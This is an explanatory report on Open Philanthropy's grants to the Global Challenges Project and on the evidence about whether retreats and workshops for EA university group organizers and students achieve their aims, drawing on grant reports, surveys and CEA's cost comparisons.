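# Open Philanthropy's funding of the Global Challenges Project and retreats for university group organizers

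## What is the Global Challenges Project, and what did Open Philanthropy pay for?

The Global Challenges Project (GCP) runs three-day workshops for students on the risks from advanced AI and from biotechnology. It began in 2021 as the Student Career Team, a group of four people who wanted to help student societies at universities, and at first it worked mostly with the students who ran those societies. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that now goes by the name Coefficient Giving, made at least three direct grants to GCP in 2023 and 2024, worth $1,624,589 together. (The Global Challenges Foundation in Sweden and the Global Challenges Programme at Reuben College, Oxford, are unrelated.)

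These societies were part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. Some of its members care most about global poverty or farm animals. Others believe in longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many of them worry about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The usual examples are engineered pandemics and AI that escapes human control.

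EA university groups are run by one or more organizers, usually students. Most groups bring in new members through an introductory fellowship, a discussion course of about eight weeks. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports these groups and runs the movement's main conferences. CEA (2023) gave the standard case for the groups, which is that universities may be especially promising places to introduce people to EA ideas and then help them act on what they have learned. Funders had a more practical reason to care, because many of the movement's most committed members had come in through a university group.

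Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from its grantmaking partner Good Ventures, the philanthropy of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The GCP grants came from the Capacity Building team, which tries to increase the number of people working to prevent global catastrophes, with a focus on AI and biosecurity. The team was formerly called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". By around spring 2024, it had made more than 1,080 grants totaling more than $350 million, according to Open Philanthropy's page *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*. GCP received under half a percent of that money, though its first grant was about twice the size of the team's average grant.

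### The Student Career Team

GCP's first known funder was the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which collects donations and regrants them to EA community projects. In April 2021 it made two grants to the founders, totaling $139,200, and explained both at some length in its report on that round, *May 2021* (2021).

The larger grant, $84,000, mostly covered a year of salaries. Emma Abele and James Aung would work full-time, and Bella Forristal and Henry Sleight half-time, so the grant came to $28,000 per full-time post. Abele had started the EA group at Brown University and, according to Abele's online biography, had also worked on EA's virtual programs and on cultivated meat research. Aung had led the Oxford group and helped develop a career mentoring scheme for EA students.

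Buck Shlegeris, the fund manager who evaluated the application, was betting mainly on these two people. Their groups had a reputation as some of the most successful anywhere, and Shlegeris thought them energetic and entrepreneurial enough to pick good projects for themselves. The Centre for Effective Altruism was already expanding its own support for university groups and hiring for it, but Shlegeris thought the work was too important to leave to a single attempt and that many projects should run at once: introductory talks by a good traveling speaker (this was to be Forristal's job), ready-made workshop content, and events for group organizers.

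The report also described how Shlegeris would judge a renewal request. He would try to find out whether organizers had found the team particularly helpful, and would assess the quality of its writing. This is a sensible way to check the service, but it gives little evidence of whether the service achieves its purpose, because organizers can be very happy with a retreat that changes nothing about what their members go on to do.

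The smaller grant, $55,200, paid travel costs and stipends for about ten student group organizers to live together in Oxford over the summer. This was the first of GCP's residential programs for organizers. Some came from groups that were barely established, and Shlegeris expected those groups to do noticeably better if their organizers spent a summer living with experienced ones. *May-August 2021*, the fund's next report (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021), recorded a cost overrun of about $10,000 and a separate $25,000 for Jake McKinnon to live with the group, because he had a strong record of helping organizers understand EA ideas more deeply. The three amounts come to roughly $9,000 per organizer, not counting Abele's and Aung's salaries.

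A further grant of $105,318 to the Student Career Team included money for the overrun, but most of it was for expansion. Writing about that grant, Shlegeris said there was "solid evidence" that the summer had produced a lot of value, but didn't describe the evidence.

By the end of 2021 the team had its present name. The following January, *September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022) reported that the fund had given the "Global Challenges Project (previously Student Career Team)" another $174,000. This money paid salaries and expenses for student groups that GCP itself managed, and contractor salaries for its core team. The fund managers said they had been impressed by the Oxford summer, the team's advice and other services for university groups, and its takeover of EA Books Direct, a book-giving service. Not counting McKinnon's grant, the EAIF had by then awarded the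 team $418,518 in about nine months.

GCP soon began running organizer retreats regularly. In April 2022 it held a three-night gathering for organizers who were attending the EA Global conference in London. According to GCP's *About the Group Organiser Summit*, it ran the event in association with the Centre for Effective Altruism to connect organizers and give them tools for their groups and their own careers. This was eleven months before the first known direct grant from Open Philanthropy.

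### The three direct grants

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | $687,589 | Several community-building projects in EA, among them a summer program for people who lead EA groups and a scheme in which experienced members mentor newer ones |
| March 2024 | $441,000 | Student workshops on reducing risks from AI and biotechnology |
| November 2024 | $496,000 | Student workshops on AI safety and biosecurity |
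| Total | $1,624,589 | |

The purpose changed between the first grant and the second. In 2023 Open Philanthropy was paying for "effective altruism (EA) community building" and named group leaders as the people a summer program would serve. A year later, and again for the third grant, it described student workshops on two particular risks and mentioned neither group leaders nor effective altruism. Students can attend such a workshop without ever running a group, so this was a different program for a different audience, even if it also consisted of a few days of scheduled sessions in a house.

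About 58 percent of Open Philanthropy's direct funding for GCP, $937,000, was for student workshops. The remaining $687,589 is the most it could have spent on GCP's retreats for organizers. The true figure is probably well below that, since the summer program was one of "a number of projects" and Open Philanthropy published no breakdown.

Open Philanthropy published very little else about these grants. Each has a two-sentence description, with the amount and purpose in one sentence and the focus area in the other. Open Philanthropy didn't state how many students or organizers would attend, how long the money should last, what earlier events had achieved or what would count as failure. The grantmakers may still have had reasons, since grantmakers often keep their assessments private, and many of the EAIF's entries are just as short. Still, it is odd that the public can read far more about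 why Shlegeris gave $84,000 than about why Open Philanthropy gave eight times as much.

The latest known direct grant was made in November 2024. Kairos, an AI safety field-building organization, has since taken over GCP, as Topaz announced on its behalf, so newer grants for the workshops may well be listed under Kairos's name. Coefficient Giving still funds this kind of event. Its call for applications, which a research center at the University of Washington reposted in CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), includes workshops and retreats.

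### Did Open Philanthropy pay for GCP's earlier work?

University groups expanded quickly in 2021 and 2022. If Open Philanthropy made its first direct grant to GCP in March 2023, its direct grants can't have paid for GCP's part in that expansion at the time. However, an earlier grant might exist, or the 2023 grant might have reimbursed work already done.

Open Philanthropy's first grant to GCP was probably the one from March 2023. When Open Philanthropy renews its support for an organization, the grant description usually says which grant the new one follows. The March 2024 description refers to the March 2023 grant, and the November 2024 description refers to the March 2024 grant, but the March 2023 description mentions no earlier grant. The EAIF's funding of GCP is also consistent with there being no earlier grant. In autumn 2021, Daniel and colleagues announced a tentative rule that the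 fund would not, by default, support organizations that already had Open Philanthropy grants and planned to ask for renewals, and the fund gave GCP $174,000 that same season. However, the rule allowed exceptions, and neither piece of evidence would reveal a grant made to one of the founders personally.

Reimbursement is harder to rule out, because Open Philanthropy gave no dates for the work. Since the grant was made in March, the more natural reading is that the "summer program for EA group leaders" was planned for the summer of 2023, but the phrase also fits what GCP had done in Oxford in 2021. At least some funders in these circles labeled retroactive grants. Daniel and colleagues, for example, listed $22,620 for Daniel Wang of the Brown group as retroactive funding for several years of past work. Open Philanthropy didn't label GCP's grant this way, but its description is so short that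 the missing label is only weak evidence against reimbursement.

Open Philanthropy and GCP were connected before 2023, even without a direct grant. In 2022 Open Philanthropy opened the University Organizer Fellowship, which Bergal and Zabel of Open Philanthropy said funds organizers and their groups' expenses. The fellowship didn't include retreats or mentorship, and Open Philanthropy expected to refer groups to other organizations that offered them, including GCP.

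Open Philanthropy's money could also reach GCP indirectly, because Open Philanthropy was funding the EAIF while the EAIF was funding GCP. It gave the fund $500,000 in October 2021 (the date is from Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*). It gave more in February 2022 and at some later point added $4,929,000, all for regranting to people and organizations that aim to grow or improve the EA community.

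The EAIF decided on its first three grants to the team, $244,518 in total, by the end of August 2021, so the October money came too late for those. It may have contributed to the $174,000, which the fund awarded at some point between September and December. Daniel and colleagues reported that by November the fund had in effect spent all its money. It had received $1.4 million in donations since January and expected to give away more than $5 million over the year. It was looking to large donors, above all Open Philanthropy, to make up the difference.

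The fund pooled its donations, so no specific part of GCP's $174,000 can be attributed to Open Philanthropy. If all of the $500,000 October grant went into that four-month round and was spread evenly over the $2.4 million the fund awarded, GCP's share would be about $36,000. Without the grant, the fund might have had to turn some applicants away, but GCP was a favorite of the fund managers and would probably have been among the last to be rejected.

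The EAIF's managers decided to support GCP in 2021. Open Philanthropy had backed their judgment in general, which is a much weaker endorsement than backing GCP's team. But the two funders were not always clearly separate. Open Philanthropy employees held leadership positions at the EAIF until they stepped down to make the movement's funders more diverse, according to a summary of the payout report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024).

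### Other grants for retreats

Open Philanthropy also gave Peter McIntyre £142,793 (about $165,257 at the time) for a retreat for members of the EA community and an early-stage project to introduce high school students to EA. Again, there is no breakdown of the amount between the two. The grant shows that Open Philanthropy would pay for retreats directly, but it is little evidence about support for organizers because the retreat was for community members in general.

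Leilani Bellamy launched Canopy Retreats, first known as EA Retreats, in the spring of 2022 to help others plan and run multi-day events. It offered advice, as well as logistical help for people who had funding but nobody to handle the logistics. It would take on gatherings of 5 to 50 people but considered 15 to 30 ideal, because above 30 "it feels like a party" and guests no longer get to know everyone. Bellamy planned to support two or three retreats that summer and at least two a month from September.

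Canopy's seed money seems to have come from the EAIF. In late 2021 the fund gave Bellamy and Lenny McCline $49,100 for ten weeks' work on a new organization that would handle all operations for other groups' events. The grant entry doesn't include the name Canopy, but the description matches, and Bellamy thanks both McCline and Max Daniel, the fund manager who evaluated the grant, in the launch post.

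No direct grant from Open Philanthropy to Canopy is known. The closest is $654,500 that Open Philanthropy gave to the Future Forum Foundation for a conference that brought together effective altruists and people from Silicon Valley, cryptocurrency and longevity research, among other groups. The organizers enlisted Canopy's help during the final weeks. Bellamy later wrote that all of the Open Philanthropy funding had arrived before the event and that nobody had applied for any of it retroactively. Some of that money may have paid for Canopy's work, but the conference was very different from a retreat for student organizers. Canopy seems not to have lasted. A later commenter on the launch post found its website down and asked whether it still existed.

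## What part did GCP and organizer retreats play in the growth of university groups in 2021 and 2022?

GCP was a small team, and while it was running the Oxford summer and its first organizer events, CEA, the EAIF and Open Philanthropy were also trying to get more students to run groups, mostly by paying them. This makes the effect of the retreats hard to separate from the effect of those other efforts.

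### Why Open Philanthropy wanted more groups

Open Philanthropy's case for university groups came largely from a survey it ran between September and November 2020 on what had led people to work on longtermist problems such as risks from AI. Advisers in each field recommended people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good, and 217 of the 242 people invited completed the survey. Open Philanthropy offered each of them $200 to answer questions that probably took about three hours.

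Open Philanthropy also gave every respondent a numerical weight, which was its advisers' best guess at how much good that person's career would do. Two people with a weight of 50 counted as much as one person with a weight of 100. The weights were meant to show whether a program had helped the most promising people, not just a lot of people. Open Philanthropy admitted that they were very rough.

Respondents mentioned 66 groups, and Open Philanthropy gave each group points based on how much people said it had helped them. University groups got 64 percent of the points, or 76 percent after weighting. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone got 44 percent, or 53 percent after weighting. When respondents listed the few things that had mattered most to them, they named EA groups more often than any of the other 33 influences that Open Philanthropy looked for.

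Groups get less credit on other measures. In August 2022 Bergal and Zabel used the measure that Zabel thought best, on which EA groups got 6 to 7 percent of the credit that respondents gave to all EA and related sources. Student groups got two-thirds to three-quarters of that, or about 4 to 5 percent of the total. This is much less than "the top influence" suggests, but it may still be a very good return, because student groups are cheap.

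Rose warned in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the data were mostly about success stories. More respondents wouldn't have fixed this, because someone who went to two meetings, found the group off-putting and never came back would not have been invited to respond. Most of the effects dated from 2015 to 2018, before GCP existed.

A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, and some said running the group was an important part of how it had affected them. If organizing a group affects people more than attending one, it could make sense to spend money on organizers, including on retreats for them, even when their groups stay small.

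Open Philanthropy acted on these results before it published them in full. In July 2021, Bergal and Zabel (2021), in *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects*, invited people to start programs for promising 15- to 25-year-olds and listed workshops and retreats among the formats they would fund. They reasoned that young people have fewer commitments and are more open to new ideas. One of their hypothetical examples, a monthly AI safety workshop for computer science undergraduates, was similar to what GCP later ran. They also warned that such programs could put young people in places where they might have bad experiences. A year later, Rose (2022), in *[AMA] Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects*, reported that Open Philanthropy had funded 25 of 94 applications and had given out more than $5 million.

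In early 2022 Zabel wrote in *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* that the team had committed about $17 million in 2019, $60 million in 2021 and already more than $65 million in 2022. She thought the earlier grants had mostly worked, so another round of evaluation would rarely change a decision. The team would therefore spend less time evaluating grants and more time creating programs that people could apply to. It would also prioritize saving committed longtermists' time over saving money. By that standard a stipend looks better than a retreat, since a retreat also takes several days of experienced people's time.

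Zabel also listed her mistakes, which were hiring too slowly, asking grantees for too much information for too long, and not pushing hard enough for promising projects with little evidence behind them. She worried that measurability bias might lead her team to favor grants with impressive numbers over closer work with a few exceptional people. She also worried that motivated reasoning might lead her to underrate the most pessimistic views about AI, because she found them frightening and because, if they were right, it would be harder for someone in her position to do much good.

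Asking grantees for less information makes sense if the answers rarely change anything, but it also makes both biases harder to catch. Zabel did name one test, saying she would be "a lot more pessimistic" about much of the team's work if early signs of growth in the community didn't pick up in the next year or two.

### How much did the groups grow?

There don't seem to be counts of university groups for both the start and the end of this period. In 2020 there were just over 220 known EA groups of all kinds, including city groups, and about 30 new ones had started each year since 2015. The available numbers for 2021 and 2022 come from particular programs.

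CEA gave special attention to 17 "focus universities," which it chose mainly for the influence it expected their graduates to have. CEA reported that in 2021–2022, 13 of them had money to pay at least one organizer, whether part-time or full-time, up from 6 the year before. It had just approved 24 grants that together paid for the equivalent of 7.4 full-time organizers, an average of about a day and a half of work per week for each grant.

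CEA ran an accelerator program for newer groups, which gave organizers training, regular calls, a stipend and a sample semester schedule. Seven groups joined the pilot in fall 2021, and 105 students completed a fellowship through them. In spring 2022, according to CEA, 30 groups with more than 60 organizers took part. That is as many groups as usually started worldwide in a year, but not all of them were new. Berkeley, for example, was in the pilot and was already a focus university.

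Georgia Tech had the most striking growth of any single university. In *EA Groups Feb 2022 Newsletter*, Tan (2022) quoted an organizer there who had 8 participants in spring 2021, 35 that fall and over 120 the next spring. About half of the spring 2022 participants were in the introductory course, and the rest were in a reading group or an AI safety course.

These figures probably overstate what anyone's support achieved. The number of universities with a funded organizer depends partly on how generous funders were, and it would rise even if funders only started paying students for work they already did. Campuses were also reopening after the pandemic. CEA thought students were leaving its online courses partly because they could meet in person again, and some groups would have grown for that reason alone.

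### Who was paying for the groups?

The push to fund organizers began before GCP did. Dalton (2020) reported in *CEA's 2020 Annual Review* that CEA had funded 20 groups that year, with new grants to those at Cambridge, Harvard, Brown, Yale and MIT, among others. In the last months of 2021, the EAIF directly paid about 20 student groups or their organizers. Daniel and colleagues listed grants from $1,500 for the group at Claremont to a total of $42,478 for the one at UCLA.

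In 2022 CEA ended its program for focus universities. It had been trying to serve those universities, new student groups and city groups all at once, and it thought it had served the focus universities worst. Their demand for basic support had more than tripled in a year, and the staff could barely keep up. CEA also worried that it seemed to "own" the area and was discouraging others from trying things. It thought Open Philanthropy was better placed to provide funding. For other kinds of support, it was excited about GCP's programs and about possible ones from Lightcone and the Cambridge and Stanford groups.

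CEA had some data to support this decision. In January 2022 it asked full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford to rate the support they had received on a scale of 1 to 7. CEA's own services averaged 4.2, and other people's averaged 5.1. Among organizers of newer groups the gap was smaller, 4.8 against 5.4. These ratings are mildly favorable to GCP, but the averages for other people's services combine GCP with Lightcone's winter retreat, an online course and other programs. CEA also noted that it had divided its own services more finely, which may have lowered their scores.

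Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship replaced the funding part of CEA's program. The fellowship was open to organizers at any university in the world, whereas CEA's program had been for the focus universities. It also covered groups about AI safety, forecasting or rationality. It did not include the hands-on help that CEA's program had offered, though CEA had tried weekly management calls with its full-time organizers and found them less useful than it had hoped.

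Under a later version of the terms, Open Philanthropy typically paid undergraduates in the US $21 to $27 an hour and full-time organizers $5,500 to $7,000 a month, plus $10,000 a year for health insurance. Groups could commonly get another $2,000 to $40,000 a year for expenses.

Bergal, who wrote the part of the announcement about whom to fund, cared most about whether organizers were truth-seeking and understood their subject. She thought ambitious organizers who lacked these qualities could do more harm than unambitious ones. By early August 2022 the program had offered money to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated, or 60 percent.

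Later that month the EA Infrastructure Fund, which had been accepting just under 85 percent of university groups, stopped taking most of their applications and referred them to Open Philanthropy or CEA. Its managers were short of time and believed that decisions about student organizers deserved more strategic thought than they could give. They acknowledged that with more decisions in one place, a mistake by Open Philanthropy would affect more groups at once. The fund could still support organizations like GCP and retreats that served several universities.

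From 2022 to 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.87 million to members of the fellowship, spread over more than a hundred places. That is about three and a half times its known direct funding of GCP. However, the fellowship started too late to explain the growth in the 2021–2022 school year.

### What else was GCP doing?

Retreats were only part of GCP's work with organizers. It also managed some groups, advised others and gave out books. Tan announced that GCP planned to take up to ten interns in Oxford and Berkeley in the summer of 2022 to work on its main community-building projects.

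GCP also wrote guidance that organizers could use without meeting its staff. GCP's *Guide to running a retreat/summit* (2022) covers every step, from choosing a date and finding a venue to handling applications and transport, and estimates how long each one takes. CEA took much of the wording and framing of its advice to new organizers from a GCP presentation. So GCP probably influenced many groups that never sent anyone to its events, and comparing groups that did and didn't attend would not capture this influence.

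As well as funding retreats, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had helped run the Stanford group and had worked on CEA's focus-university team, to visit groups at several US universities. He would use the money to cover the groups' expenses and to pay organizers for running their groups or advising students. A visitor can see how a group works and pay for what it lacks, which is difficult at a retreat, but can only be on one campus at a time and doesn't bring organizers together as a retreat does.

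### How much of the growth came from retreats?

GCP's retreats probably account for little of the growth. Its April 2022 summit took place after all the counts above, and of its known residential programs, only the Oxford summer, with about ten organizers, came early enough to have affected them. CEA did give GCP, then called the Student Career Team, part of the credit for the rise from 6 funded universities to 13, because the team had probably encouraged people to apply. Ten people could make a real difference to a count that rose by seven, so the Oxford summer may have mattered more than its size suggests.

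CEA's retreats reached more people. In the summer of 2021 it ran a fellowship and two retreats to get more applicants for its organizer grants, and its staff talked to the organizers in Oxford. In roughly the second half of the year, its retreats for focus universities had 125 attendees. CEA thought its work at those universities had produced at least 10 part-time organizers who wouldn't otherwise have been organizing. The retreats surely weren't responsible for all ten, since the same team also evaluated over 50 funding applications and answered 200 requests for calls. Even if they were, that would be one new organizer for about every twelve attendees.

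Even if there had been no retreats in 2021, most of the 13 universities would probably still have had a paid organizer, because grants were available and CEA was advertising them. Since the figure includes only funded organizers, it would have been close to zero without the grants, however good the retreats were. Georgia Tech's experience is consistent with this. Its group was in CEA's accelerator pilot and got $8,760 from the EAIF, and the organizer whom Tan quoted attributed its success to readings that "just really click with some people" and to facilitating being easier than expected.

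The better argument for retreats is that they might improve the quality of groups. In the 2020 survey a few groups did far better than the rest, and Zabel thought that moderately better organizers could make a large difference. She was fairly confident, for example, that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth it if it made a very strong group, rather than a median one, 5 percentage points more likely. For a student who works ten hours a week for thirty weeks, that raise costs $4,500. The Oxford summer cost about twice that per organizer, so by the same reasoning it would have been worth the money if it raised those chances by about 10 points. It isn't absurd to hope for that from a summer spent living with experienced organizers, but no published data show whether it happened.

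## What happens at a retreat, and what do the results show?

GCP's April 2022 summit began on Monday, April 18, the morning after EA Global London ended. The organizers travelled by coach from the conference venue to Luckley Farm, in the countryside, and were back in London by lunchtime on Thursday. Food, transport and lodging were free. GCP also offered to reimburse everyone it accepted to the summit for the costs of attending EA Global, including the ticket, travel and accommodation.

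Any active organizer or committee member of an EA student group could apply. GCP didn't have room for everyone, so it planned to choose the people it thought would get the most out of the summit. This was a sensible way to allocate places, but it makes the results harder to interpret. If the attendees' groups did well afterwards, the reason may be that GCP picked organizers whose groups would have done well anyway.

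The later student workshops typically have 20 to 35 attendees, who pay $35 for meals and accommodation, according to GCP's *AI Safety and Biosecurity Workshop*. At least one workshop, GCP's *Existential Risk Workshop* in Berkeley over Thanksgiving, was free. For 2025 GCP planned six workshops, three in Oxford, two in Boston and one in Berkeley, with travel support for students who needed it. Kairos paused the workshops when it took over, so the last of the six may not have happened. They have since resumed, and Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed one in Oxford for June 2026.

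Besides attending sessions on the risks, students meet people who work on AI safety and biosecurity and receive career advice. GCP invited applications from students who weren't sure how important these risks were, as well as from students planning careers around them. It assigned reading beforehand so that everyone would know the basics.

The test of an organizer summit is whether the organizers run better groups afterward, and for a student workshop it is whether the students themselves go on to do something different.

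### Levin's argument for retreats

Trevor Levin, who helped organize EA students at Harvard, made the fullest argument for retreats in *University Groups Should Do More Retreats* (2022), published the same month as the summit. He withdrew much of the argument the next year. He started from a story he kept hearing at conferences, in which someone more or less agreed with EA's ideas about which problems matter most but carried on with their old plans until they went on a retreat and realized they should actually change their life.

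Levin's explanation was that students usually meet EA ideas in something like a classroom, where they are used to discussing ideas without acting on them. He also thought high-achieving students choose careers largely based on identity. He had seen himself as a public policy generalist, and he needed to feel safe giving that up before he could ask what would do the most good. An hour's discussion each week gives people little chance to do this, whereas a retreat gives them days of private conversation and time to think, among people who already take the ideas seriously. Levin thought changes that might otherwise take months or years could happen in a day or two.

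This explanation is plausible, but Levin's evidence has the same weakness as Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, because he heard mostly from people who had stayed involved. And if people change their plans partly because everyone around them has similar plans, a student could come home with a new career in mind without having heard a better argument for it.

Levin listed what he thought a good retreat needs:

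- Fewer than half of the attendees are new to EA.
- It takes place when students aren't busy, ideally in the first weeks of the fall semester or over a long weekend.
- People stay for at least one night and preferably two.
- There is a lot of time for one-on-one conversations, including walks, and some structured reflection in groups. One example is a Hamming circle, in which a few people take turns talking through their most important problem.
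- There is free time, and an obvious place to spend it together.
- Whoever is leading sessions isn't also driving off to fetch lunch.
- The program encourages people to believe that they can make a difference to global problems.
- The setting is natural, if possible with a visible horizon.

He was less sure about inviting people who worked on EA causes professionally. They made retreats more exciting but also more work to plan, and he suggested aiming for at least one per ten attendees.

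A reader, Michael Chen, asked how long a retreat takes to organize and how many people change their plans afterwards. Levin answered for Harvard's spring retreat, which had about 32 attendees. He estimated three or four hours for the venue, five or six for writing to attendees and two for planning the program, which comes to 10 to 12 hours. He then guessed, "not with much confidence," that 5 to 10 percent of attendees make a major change in their priorities. His example was someone who goes from finding EA a cool way to think about climate policy to being alarmed about existential risk. He thought the median attendee just gets slightly more into EA.

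With 32 attendees, Levin's guess implies that 1.6 to 3.2 people made a major change, or one for every three to eight hours of planning. Few uses of an organizer's time would be better than that, but the estimate depends almost entirely on the guess. If the true rate were 1 percent, the expected number of major changes would be about 0.3, and each would take more than 30 hours of planning. If half of the people who changed would have done so anyway, the planning time for each change the retreat caused would double. Levin also described changes in what people thought was important, which may or may not affect what jobs they take.

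The hour count is also low. It excludes the time that the organizers and the 32 attendees spent at the retreat over the weekend. The organizers had less to prepare than they might have, because Levin had run another retreat a month earlier, his team already had workshops ready, and the venue provided the food.

The other retreat, on policy in Washington, took about 35 hours to plan, roughly three times as long. Levin still guessed that it was the better investment, unless policy work turns out to have very little value. That guess makes sense if the Washington retreat's attendees were more likely to end up in important jobs, but it also means that planning hours per changed mind are a poor way to compare retreats.

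A retreat for group organizers had made community building one of Levin's top two priorities. After Icecone (probably the winter retreat that Lightcone ran), he went from expecting to work in biosecurity to expecting to work in AI policy or on the EA movement itself. Chen had made many connections at retreats and conferences but hadn't become significantly more motivated or ambitious.

### What attendees and organizers reported

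Seven attendees of a December 2021 retreat for UK university organizers wrote down what they got from it. They said they were not weighing the benefits against the costs. One attendee had already found a co-founder for an EA journal, another had applied for funding they wouldn't otherwise have applied for, and another had hosted a social event for 23 people. Other benefits were still only intentions, such as spending an extra three or four hours a week on organizing.

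One attendee learned most of the important things from Henry Sleight of GCP, who was at this retreat but extremely busy. An hour-long call with him might have had some of the same benefit. Another attendee thought they would have picked up much of the advice in online calls anyway. But several said the retreat had made them more motivated, especially those from small groups who had rarely met many committed people at once.

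Since the seven chose to contribute and were mainly collecting positive outcomes, their comments show that a retreat can have these effects but not how often it does.

More numbers are available for a retreat that the groups at Northwestern, Chicago, Michigan and Wisconsin–Madison ran together on April 8–10, 2022. About 40 people attended. Half were promising members who had recently finished a fellowship, and the rest were mostly organizers from other universities and people with jobs. Six organizers spent about 80 hours preparing, seven or eight times Levin's figure for Harvard. They canceled most of Sunday after two people tested positive for COVID.

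Thirty people answered a survey before the retreat and 15 answered one afterwards. On average, respondents said they would feel comfortable asking 6.4 people in EA for a favor before the retreat and 12.5 after it. All 15 thought the retreat was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done, and 11 thought it was at least three times as good.

Career plans showed no such improvement. Before the retreat, 15 of the 21 people whose answers appear in the results (71 percent) put their chance of pursuing a high-impact career at 60 percent or more. Afterwards, 4 of 7 (57 percent) did. With only seven people, one answer changes the result by 14 points, so the drop provides almost no evidence of how the retreat affected career plans.

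The falling response rate also makes the positive results less reliable. If the most enthusiastic half of the attendees answered the second survey, the averages would have risen even if nobody had changed. The organizers admitted they had done a poor job of collecting data on their main goal, increasing the number of highly engaged members. They were still about 75 percent confident that attendees would be more engaged in later semesters than if they had stayed at home.

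*Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats* (Farestvedt, 2024) is the broadest review, covering 15 retreats that CEA had funded for university, city and national groups. Farestvedt, a CEA intern, interviewed 11 organizers and 4 attendees and read the budgets and feedback surveys. The benefit attendees reported most often was deeper connections with people they already knew slightly. Farestvedt theorized that these friendships make people feel at home in a group, so they stay longer or become organizers, which makes them more likely to do something useful.

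The interviews and surveys support the first step of this theory much better than the last. Most of the surveys took place on the final day, when attendees were likely to feel close to each other and had not yet had time to do anything else. Most of the interviewees had organized the retreats they were describing. Farestvedt did find some concrete results. A retreat in Hungary probably helped one attendee meet a future employer in AI safety, and someone started an AI safety group because of a 2024 retreat in the Midwest. At that retreat and one in New Zealand, 7 of 16 attendees applied for advice from the careers organization 80,000 Hours. But Farestvedt chose the most impressive stories, and nobody knows how many of those people would have ended up in the same jobs and projects without the retreats.

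Farestvedt also found that people usually got less from a retreat if they had been to one before. This favors GCP's student workshops over repeated summits for the same organizers, but only slightly. Newcomers got some of their benefit from meeting experienced attendees, and retreats with a specific purpose, such as career planning, could still help people who had already been to a casual one.

### Are conferences better value?

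In 2023 CEA compared seven retreats it had funded in the second half of 2022 with EAGx conferences from the same period. Local organizers run these regional EA conferences with CEA's support. About 500 attendees answered a survey three to eight months after the events. CEA counted as a "connection" anyone an attendee had met at the event and would now feel comfortable asking for a favor.

| Events | Cost per person | Connections per person |
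|---|---|---|
| Five EAGx conferences | $880 | 7.1 |
| Seven CEA-funded retreats | $1,573 | 6.8 |
| Four EA Netherlands retreats | €260 at the most expensive of the first three, without staff time | 4.6 |
| University retreats in Farestvedt's sample | About $137 from CEA | Not measured |

The retreats cost nearly twice as much per person as the conferences and produced about the same number of connections. In its central estimates, CEA found the conferences 1.4 to 2.1 times as cost-effective as the retreats, depending on the measure, and it was about 75 percent confident that the conferences were more cost-effective. Part of the gap came from adjusting for what would have happened without CEA. CEA thought 35 percent of the retreats' value would have existed anyway, compared with 16 percent for the conferences, partly because retreat organizers could have found other funders.

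The retreats did best on the measure closest to what a funder wants. CEA gave points to attendees' written accounts of what they had gained, from 1 for being inspired to take a cause more seriously to 50 for starting a project. After the adjustment, the retreats earned 0.92 points per attendee and the conferences 0.72, but the retreats were too expensive for this to make them better value for money. A summit for longtermist organizers, probably the event most like GCP's, had the highest average of any event, at 2 points.

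A reader suggested checking how much the result depended on a few very high scores. When CEA capped every score at 5, the conferences' advantage shrank from 40 percent to about 5 percent. All 18 scores above 5 came from people at conferences, but so did 90 percent of all responses. Even if retreats produced such high scores just as often, there would be roughly a 15 percent chance that none of the 18 came from retreats.

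The comparison also depends on how much these retreats cost. They averaged 18 people each, and some of the budgets included travel grants and organizers' salaries. The Dutch retreats were shorter and produced about a third fewer connections per person, but cost about 80 percent less. CEA's analyst later said high spending on community building in 2022 had probably inflated the costs in the sample, though he thought conferences could be much cheaper too.

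In December 2025 the Fieldbuilding Blog's *Against (most) community retreats (FBB #12)* argued more generally that a typical retreat covers all costs for about 20 people, of whom only a couple are skilled and committed enough to end up in an important job. It said that local groups are too small to be selective and that turning away their own members would be awkward. In its view, these groups could instead hold a one-day summit for several times as many people at a similar cost.

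This objection applies only partly to GCP's workshops. GCP recruits from many universities and turns applicants away, and the blog explicitly made an exception for international retreats for highly talented young people. But GCP also pays for some students to travel across a continent, which makes its workshops more expensive than a local group's weekend in a rented house.

Defenders of retreats replied that counting connections misses how close they are. One person who had been to about five EA conferences said that after six months they would ask practically nobody they had met there for a favor, but they still considered basically everyone from one retreat a decade earlier a friend. Experiences like this may be more common than CEA's numbers suggest, because its measure counts a close friend and a useful acquaintance the same. But CEA's respondents reported about as many connections months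 later as they had at the events, so conference connections don't usually disappear that quickly.

Another reply was that retreats and conferences might work best together. A student who feels like an impostor may be too nervous to approach anyone senior at a conference, while a retreat gives them confidence but no job leads. If they went to both, they might apply for something. The Fieldbuilding Blog argued that there were cheaper ways to help such a student, and that most groups can't afford both events in the same year.

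All of this relies on people knowing what an event did for them. They may credit it with a job they would have found anyway. They may also underestimate its effect, as one reader told CEA, because someone whose goals have changed may remember only a nice weekend. Asking the same questions of people who didn't attend would help with both problems, and a 2024 survey did this for EAGx conferences. It found no changes in attendees' behavior or attitudes after six months. If people overstate the benefits of conferences, they may also overstate the similar benefits they report from retreats.

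### GCP's own results

GCP doesn't seem to have published any outcome data from its summits or workshops. The closest substitute is a statement by Kairos, which had seen some of the data when it announced the takeover. In the announcement, Topaz wrote that GCP had a strong record of motivating highly talented people to work on AI safety and biosecurity. GCP cost about as much per participant as SPAR, Kairos's remote research mentorship program, and Kairos believed that GCP's impact on participants was "within an order of magnitude of SPAR's."

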